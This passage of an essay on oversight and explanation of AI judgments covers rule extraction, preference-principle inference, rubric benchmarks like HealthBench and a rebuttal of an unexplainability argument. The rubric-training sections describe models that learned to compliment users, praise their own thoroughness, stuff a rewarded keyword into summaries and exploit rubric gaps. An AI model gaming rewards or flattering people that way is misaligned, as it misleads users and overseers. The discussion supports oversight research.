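On four test problems, including the diagnosis of heart disease, the trees agreed with their networks in roughly 85 to 95 percent of new cases and were more accurate than trees learned directly from the same data. The networks were very small by current standards, and each case had a fixed list of features that already had names.

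### A rulebook or a reason

TREPAN's tree is a set of rules meant to reproduce all of a model's verdicts. Often a person needs only the reasons for a single verdict. A woman whose bank has refused her a loan, for example, wants to know what counted against her application. "Your income is too low for this amount" may be the right answer for her even if the bank lends the same amount to people with her income who have savings.

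MYCIN explained a verdict by printing the rules it had used, so explaining one case and writing out the rules were the same job. For a trained model they are separate. Reasons for one case can be short, but they are harder to test than a rulebook, because many reasons fit any one verdict. A rulebook predicts the verdicts in new cases, so anyone can count how often it is wrong. One can test a reason by changing the case. If a bank's model refuses a woman's application and still refuses it after someone raises the income on her form, her income was not the deciding factor.

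### Compressing people's choices into principles

Developers train language models partly on comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a network called a reward model learns to predict the picks. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. These scores strongly influence how the language model behaves, but they come without reasons.

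Under constitutional AI, a technique from the company Anthropic, people write down principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, went the other way, from the picks to the principles:

1. A language model reads each pair of answers, sees which one the person picked, and proposes principles that would explain the pick, such as choosing the more polite answer.
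2. The program groups principles that are nearly the same and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model applies each principle to every pair and notes which answer it favors, or that it is irrelevant.
4. The program drops principles that don't help or that apply to less than a tenth of the pairs. It ranks the rest by right verdicts minus wrong ones and keeps the top few, usually five.

To test how well the list captured the picks, the researchers had a language model judge new pairs using only the finished list. Agreement is hard to interpret because language models already share most people's tastes and would agree with many of the picks without any list. The most informative test therefore reversed every pick in AlpacaEval, a public collection of picks. GPT-4o agreed with 27 percent of the reversed picks on its own and with 66 percent when given principles drawn from 65 pairs. In a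 repeat with 324 pairs, the figures were 34 and 61 percent.

A model that agrees with 27 percent of reversed picks disagrees with 73 percent, so reversing its verdicts would have scored 73 percent. The principles scored 66 percent. In the larger test they scored 61 percent, against 66 percent for reversing the verdicts. By this estimate, the five sentences of principles did five to seven points worse than the model's own unwritten preferences, reversed. The loss may be larger, because Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few principles opposed to a model's preferences can push it into an opposite role, so that it reverses its verdicts even on pairs the principles don't cover. In that case, much of the 66 percent came from the model that read the principles and not from their text.

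How well the principles work also depends on which model applies them. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, did no better than chance with the same principles that GPT-4o had written and used. Anthropic's Claude models did better than GPT-3.5 but worse than GPT-4o. Polanyi had argued that every explicit statement depends on the reader's tacit skill in applying it, and here researchers could vary that skill by switching models while keeping the text the same.

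Different runs also gave different principles. With the original picks, three of six runs produced principles favoring wordy or repetitive answers, and one produced a principle favoring concise ones. Findeis and colleagues stress that several quite different lists may fit the same picks equally well, and that a good fit doesn't show that anyone used those principles. Bloomfield had made the same point about rules that experts approve.

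The lists are still useful for finding biases. In a separate test on some 13,000 pairs, the principle "choose the overly long answer" applied to 97 percent of the pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models, and matched the pick in 57 percent of those. Preferring a numbered list matched 73 percent of the AlpacaEval picks it applied to, but it applied to only 12 percent of pairs. Someone who followed this preference where it applied and guessed everywhere else would be right about 53 percent of the time, so it accounts for very little of what people chose overall.

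The same experiments included a method, adapted from a system called PopAlign, in which a model writes new principles for each pair. The model writes them without seeing any of the picks, so they contain no information about the judge, though they can look as good as a rulebook. One of them, for example, asks for an answer that is accurate, relevant and practical. The principles justified whatever the model would have chosen anyway, and the method failed on the reversed picks.

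### Features with names

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring differences between answers before considering which answer people picked. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They then trained a small network to represent each difference with 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model described each feature, for example as "uses emojis", based on pairs in which that feature was strong.

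They did this for seven collections of picks and tested how well the features predict the picks. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, so guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 and a reward model 0.766. By their calculation, the features achieved 67 percent of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84 percent of the full embeddings' improvement, which puts the embeddings at about 0.70. Most of the gap between the features and the reward model therefore came from turning answers into embeddings, before the step that made them readable. Using 128 features instead of 32 didn't improve the predictions.

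The 0.672 comes from the features' numerical values, but a person reads only the descriptions. When a language model judged new pairs by the descriptions, its judgments had an average correlation of 0.33 with the values, and about 20 of the 32 descriptions passed a statistical test. (Movva and colleagues also call this correlation "fidelity", but it measures how well a description fits one feature, not how well the rules fit the judge.) Someone applying the descriptions by hand would presumably score below 0.672 when predicting the picks.

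In one collection, people also explained why they picked an answer. When a language model compared these explanations with the pair's active features, 60 percent matched at least one, compared with 33 percent for the same number of inactive features. The explanations therefore contain some information about what drove the choice, but a third of them would have matched by chance.

The descriptions were useful because they put learned preferences into words, which let people find and correct ones the developers would not have endorsed. In the picks from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), an answer that refused the request was 31 percentage points less likely to win, and the winning answer was often unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the picks in up to 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test, where guessing gives 25 percent, rose from 9 to 46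 percent, and its other scores stayed about the same.

In a collection called Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the people who made the picks placed themselves at the political center or on the left. The examples suggest that these answers lost because they brought up sustainability when it had nothing to do with the question, rather than because people opposed it. The rule that answers emphasizing sustainability tend to lose is accurate for predicting those picks, but like MYCIN's rules, it leaves out the reason. A model trained on the picks could carry the dislike over to questions where sustainability matters.

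Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct a program's descriptions of their preferences. After a person chose between two actions in a moral dilemma, the program printed what it inferred from the choice, such as how much the person likes actions that keep personal matters private. The person could confirm, remove or change the inference, and the program adjusted its estimate toward these answers. This resembles what TEIRESIAS did for MYCIN's experts, except that here the program proposes the rule. In experiments with 450 people on dilemmas and 449 on films, the program predicted new choices better when restricted to named preferences. People's corrections could improve its predictions further, and participants preferred the resulting profiles of themselves.

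Ten or fifteen named preferences captured 14 to 17 percent of the variation among dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6 percent of the variation among language models' answers. A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean the preferences misrepresent the judgment, because most differences between two options don't matter to anyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown over Penn State, but not because Brown comes first alphabetically. Compared with the best possible set of the same size, the named preferences captured about half as much variation for dilemmas, films and wines, but only about a seventh as much for language models' answers.

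*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) instead divided the judge into parts. It trained a reward model made of 20 smaller ones, called experts, with a component that sends each pair to a few of them. One expert handles requests for advice about a personal, professional or academic problem. The experts were more coherent than the features from the Movva method, and the whole model kept strong accuracy. A reader can learn from an expert's description which cases it handles, but not how it scores an answer, which still depends on learned numbers.

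### How long the text has to be

Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, tested how much information a short text can carry by making it the only link between two language models. One model read a student's answers to dozens of mathematics questions and wrote a summary of what the student knew. The other predicted from the summary alone whether the student would answer new questions correctly. Any drop in accuracy compared with a model that reads the full record shows how much useful information the summary lost.

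The table shows their results alongside those from the studies of people's choices. The last column gives the score without the restriction to readable text. For Findeis and colleagues, this is the score of GPT-4o's verdicts when reversed.

| Written form | What it has to predict | Score with the text | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About five principles (Findeis and colleagues) | reversed picks, small test | 66% | 73% |
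| About five principles (Findeis and colleagues) | reversed picks, larger test | 61% | 66% |
| 32 features, about 4 per pair (Movva and colleagues) | picks in seven collections | 0.672 (AUC) | 0.766 (AUC) |
| Summary by GPT-4o (Berthon and van der Schaar) | answers of simulated students | 80% | 85% |
| Summary by GPT-5 (Berthon and van der Schaar) | answers of simulated students | 87% | 87% |
| Summary by GPT-4o (Berthon and van der Schaar) | answers of real students | 66% | 66% |
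| Summary by GPT-5 (Berthon and van der Schaar) | answers of real students | 68% | 71% |

The scores come from different tasks, so only the gaps within a row are comparable. The rows about real students are weaker evidence than they look, because those students answered 68 percent of the questions correctly. Always predicting that the student would answer correctly would have done about as well as GPT-5 with its summary.

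Berthon and van der Schaar also found that the gap between the summary and the full record shrank as they allowed longer summaries. For one real student, predictions from a summary limited to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) were wrong on two of four test questions, while those from summaries limited to 256 and 512 tokens were right on all four. The shortest summary mentioned trouble with "more complex fractions", and the longest listed particular operations, such as adding algebraic fractions when one denominator is a multiple of the other.

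Most of the error came from writing the summaries rather than from using them to predict answers. The researchers had built each simulated student from a short description of the skills the student had mastered and the mistakes the student always made. Given that description, GPT-4o predicted 98 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 80 percent from a summary it had written itself. The 98 percent can't show that a text can hold everything about a real student, because the descriptions completely defined the simulated ones. When GPT-4o wrote the summaries and a much smaller model made the predictions, 77 percent were correct, compared with 67 percent when the roles were reversed. The builders of expert systems had also found that putting knowledge into words was harder than using it.

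People can also add to such a text. When the researchers removed every question on one skill from the record and inserted one sentence about the student's command of that skill, accuracy rose from 75 to 79 percent. A teacher could write such a sentence after an informal conversation.

A longer text is usually more faithful and harder to check, but length isn't the only thing that affects readability. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) mentions a case reported by Lavrač in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. Doctors may distrust a short tree that leaves out findings they expect to see.

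### Rubrics

Experts now write rules for overseeing language models mainly as rubrics, which are lists of criteria, often with points attached, that a grader uses to mark an answer. The largest public example in medicine is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025). For its 5,000 conversations about health, 262 physicians who had between them practiced in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn.

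Here is an invented rubric for a user who writes that her father has had crushing chest pain for half an hour:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | +10 | met | met |
| Advises against driving him to hospital herself | +4 | not met | met |
| Asks whether he has a history of heart disease | +3 | met | met |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −8 | not met | not met |
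| **Score** | | 13 of 17 (76%) | 17 of 17 (100%) |

MYCIN's specialists wrote rules that had to work for every patient with a certain kind of infection. A HealthBench physician writes an average of about ten criteria for a single conversation, which removes most of the difficulty of foreseeing exceptions. But each rubric covers only its own conversation, so 5,000 conversations required work from 262 physicians.

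A language model, GPT-4.1, does the grading, since no panel of physicians could grade every answer from every new model. OpenAI compared its grades with physicians' grades on 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of about 0.71, where 1 is perfect. This score averages how well the grader identifies criteria that an answer meets and criteria that it doesn't. GPT-4.1 scored better than the average physician in five of the seven kinds of conversation, so it is about as reliable as one physician checking another, though physicians disagree quite often. The comparison doesn't cover the tens of thousands of criteria that apply to only one conversation each.

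The project also had physicians write their own answers. Without help, they scored below the newest models. When they started from answers by September 2024 models, they improved them, but they could not improve answers by April 2025 models. The newest models may have written better answers. A busy doctor may also write three sentences that would serve the patient well but meet few criteria, and the score can't distinguish these explanations.

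### Training on the rubric

A rubric can also supply the training signal. In 2024 Mu and colleagues at OpenAI wrote yes-or-no statements about an answer by hand, such as whether it contains an apology, and used a weighted sum of the results to train models. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric for every training prompt. A model trained on these rubrics scored up to about 30 percent higher, in relative terms, on part of HealthBench than one trained on a single overall mark for each answer. This is good evidence that separate criteria make a better training signal than one number. But HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, so it would probably not detect habits that please only rubric graders.

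Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, wrote more than 10,000 criteria and found that their models opened answers by complimenting the user and closed them by remarking on how thorough the answer was. They had to add criteria that penalized both habits. Praise probably also helped the tutoring replies that outscored those of expert teachers in the study by Cho and colleagues (2026).

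To encourage summaries that mention a student's misconceptions, Berthon and van der Schaar rewarded any summary that contained the word "misconception". After a few training steps, the share of summaries with the word rose from under 80 percent to over 95 percent. This is evidence, as they say, that a reward can steer a model, but the reward is the same whether or not the student holds the misconception.

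People's choices between answers can mislead a model in a similar way. In a dataset of these choices from Anthropic, Movva and colleagues found that answers which deflected a question or expressed uncertainty were 14 percentage points less likely to be chosen. People probably wanted help where help was possible, but a model trained on their choices may learn never to sound unsure.

In the chest pain example, an answer could greet the user warmly, explain the anatomy of the heart for eight paragraphs and still meet every criterion that answer B met, as long as the ninth paragraph told her to call an ambulance, advised against driving him herself and asked whether he has a history of heart disease. The physician who wrote the rubric didn't think to require that the ambulance come first, because no colleague would put it last. This hardly matters until a model is trained on the rubric, because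 answers that meet the criteria tend to be good in other ways too. Training weakens that connection by rewarding any answer that meets the criteria, including answers no doctor would give.

The developer can add a criterion about the order, but the rubric then needs upkeep, much as XCON did. The effort needed for rare cases probably rises here too, since each new trick is rarer and takes more reading to find. Rubrics are also worse off than XCON's rules because training keeps pushing a model toward any gaps in its rubric, while the customers who placed XCON's unusual orders were not trying to find gaps.

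### The argument that it can't be done

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, uses the history of expert systems to argue that no amount of rule-writing could capture a large language model (LLM). The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain an LLM.
2. A full explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that describes what the LLM does with every input.
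3. A set of human-readable rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than LLMs, as forty years of experience show.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the LLM can do, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that the abilities that make LLMs valuable are exactly the ones that nobody can write down as rules.

The argument's weak point is the term "expert system", which changes meaning between the third and fourth steps. In the third, it covers any set of readable rules that anyone could ever write. In the fourth, it means the systems people actually built, with a few thousand rules each, or tens of millions of assertions in Cyc. The fact that these fell short of LLMs shows that nobody has written a sufficient set of rules, but not that no such set exists. In Berry and Broadbent's experiment, for example, a one-line rule governed the sugar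 factory, though practiced managers failed to state it.

The fourth step also overstates the history. Language models now do far more than any expert system did, so Cheng is right about breadth. But "strictly weaker" means that expert systems did nothing better. DENDRAL's generator provably found every structure that met its constraints, and in 2025 DXplain still did at least as well on 36 difficult diagnoses as two language models that were already old.

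Whether a set of rules is readable depends on its length. Every step a neural network takes on a digital computer is a simple operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, on numbers with a fixed number of digits. Written out, these steps are a complete set of rules for everything the network does, and a schoolchild could follow any one of them. But the list would have billions of lines, so nobody would call it an explanation. Even Cyc's 30 million assertions would take 250 person-years to read at one minute each. Cheng's argument is much more plausible as the claim that any rules short enough for a person to read will miss some of what an LLM does. Cheng cites the Complexity Gap Theorem (2025), which states that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong for some inputs. The gaps in the table above are consistent with this. But the theorem doesn't specify which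 inputs these are, and it gives no reason to think they are the valuable ones.

Cheng anticipates this objection and argues that if-then rules, however many there are, cannot capture variables that depend on one another continuously. The example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi* whose knife never meets resistance. The best cut depends on the angle of the wrist, the thickness and wear of the blade, the gap between the bones, the direction of the muscle, the force, and the particular ox, and the best value of each depends on all the others.

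Counting the rules suggests that the obstacle is the amount of work. If the cook's decision depends on seven quantities and ten levels of each are precise enough, a table covering every combination has 10^7 entries. At three minutes an entry, the rate in the pathology laboratories, writing it would take 250 person-years, which is hopeless in practice. Three more quantities would make it take a thousand times longer. But finer levels would bring the table as close to the cook's skill as anyone liked, and a formula might do the same in far less space, as equations do for the planets, which also all act on each other at once. Cheng partly accepts this, writing in one passage that a thick enough manual could in theory describe the cook's skill, but in a later one that the obstacle is one of principle.

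Cheng also rules out getting help from a machine, arguing that an LLM can't explain itself because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a system from fully describing itself, and that a larger system that explained it would need explaining in turn. But Gödel's theorem is about which statements of arithmetic a formal system can prove, and a program can print its own complete text. The larger system doesn't need explaining either, because a person can check its explanation by trying it on new cases, as Findeis and colleagues did, without understanding the model that wrote it.

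Even if the proof worked, it would show only that no readable set of rules covers all of an LLM's abilities at once, which is a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion. It might still be possible to write down a particular ability, such as how the model grades an essay or decides that a request is dangerous. Cheng accepts that partial and local explanations are valuable for safety, and recommends limiting what a system can do, through permissions and physical barriers, rather than relying on its good intentions. Such limits are easy to write as rules because they describe actions and don't have to describe the system's judgment.

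### Checking one answer

People can do much of oversight without a rulebook or a full explanation. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 may take dozens of divisions, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, regardless of how a person or program found it. Similarly, Digital's technicians could discover a bad XCON configuration by trying to build it.

How well a person can check a judgment depends on the kind of judgment. A medical diagnosis often predicts something that a further test can confirm, as Cyc's chains from gene to disease did. The only such test for Christiano and colleagues' transit system would be to build it and wait ten years. Some answers fall in between, and a person can check them in part by asking why and following the reasons down to facts that need no further support. Lenat and Marcus wanted a trustworthy AI to allow this kind of checking.

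A partial check is much more useful for rejecting an answer than for approving one. A doctor can reject a prescription for penicillin after reading the one line of the patient's record that lists an allergy. To approve it, the doctor has to be satisfied that nothing else is wrong, and there may be no list of everything that could be.
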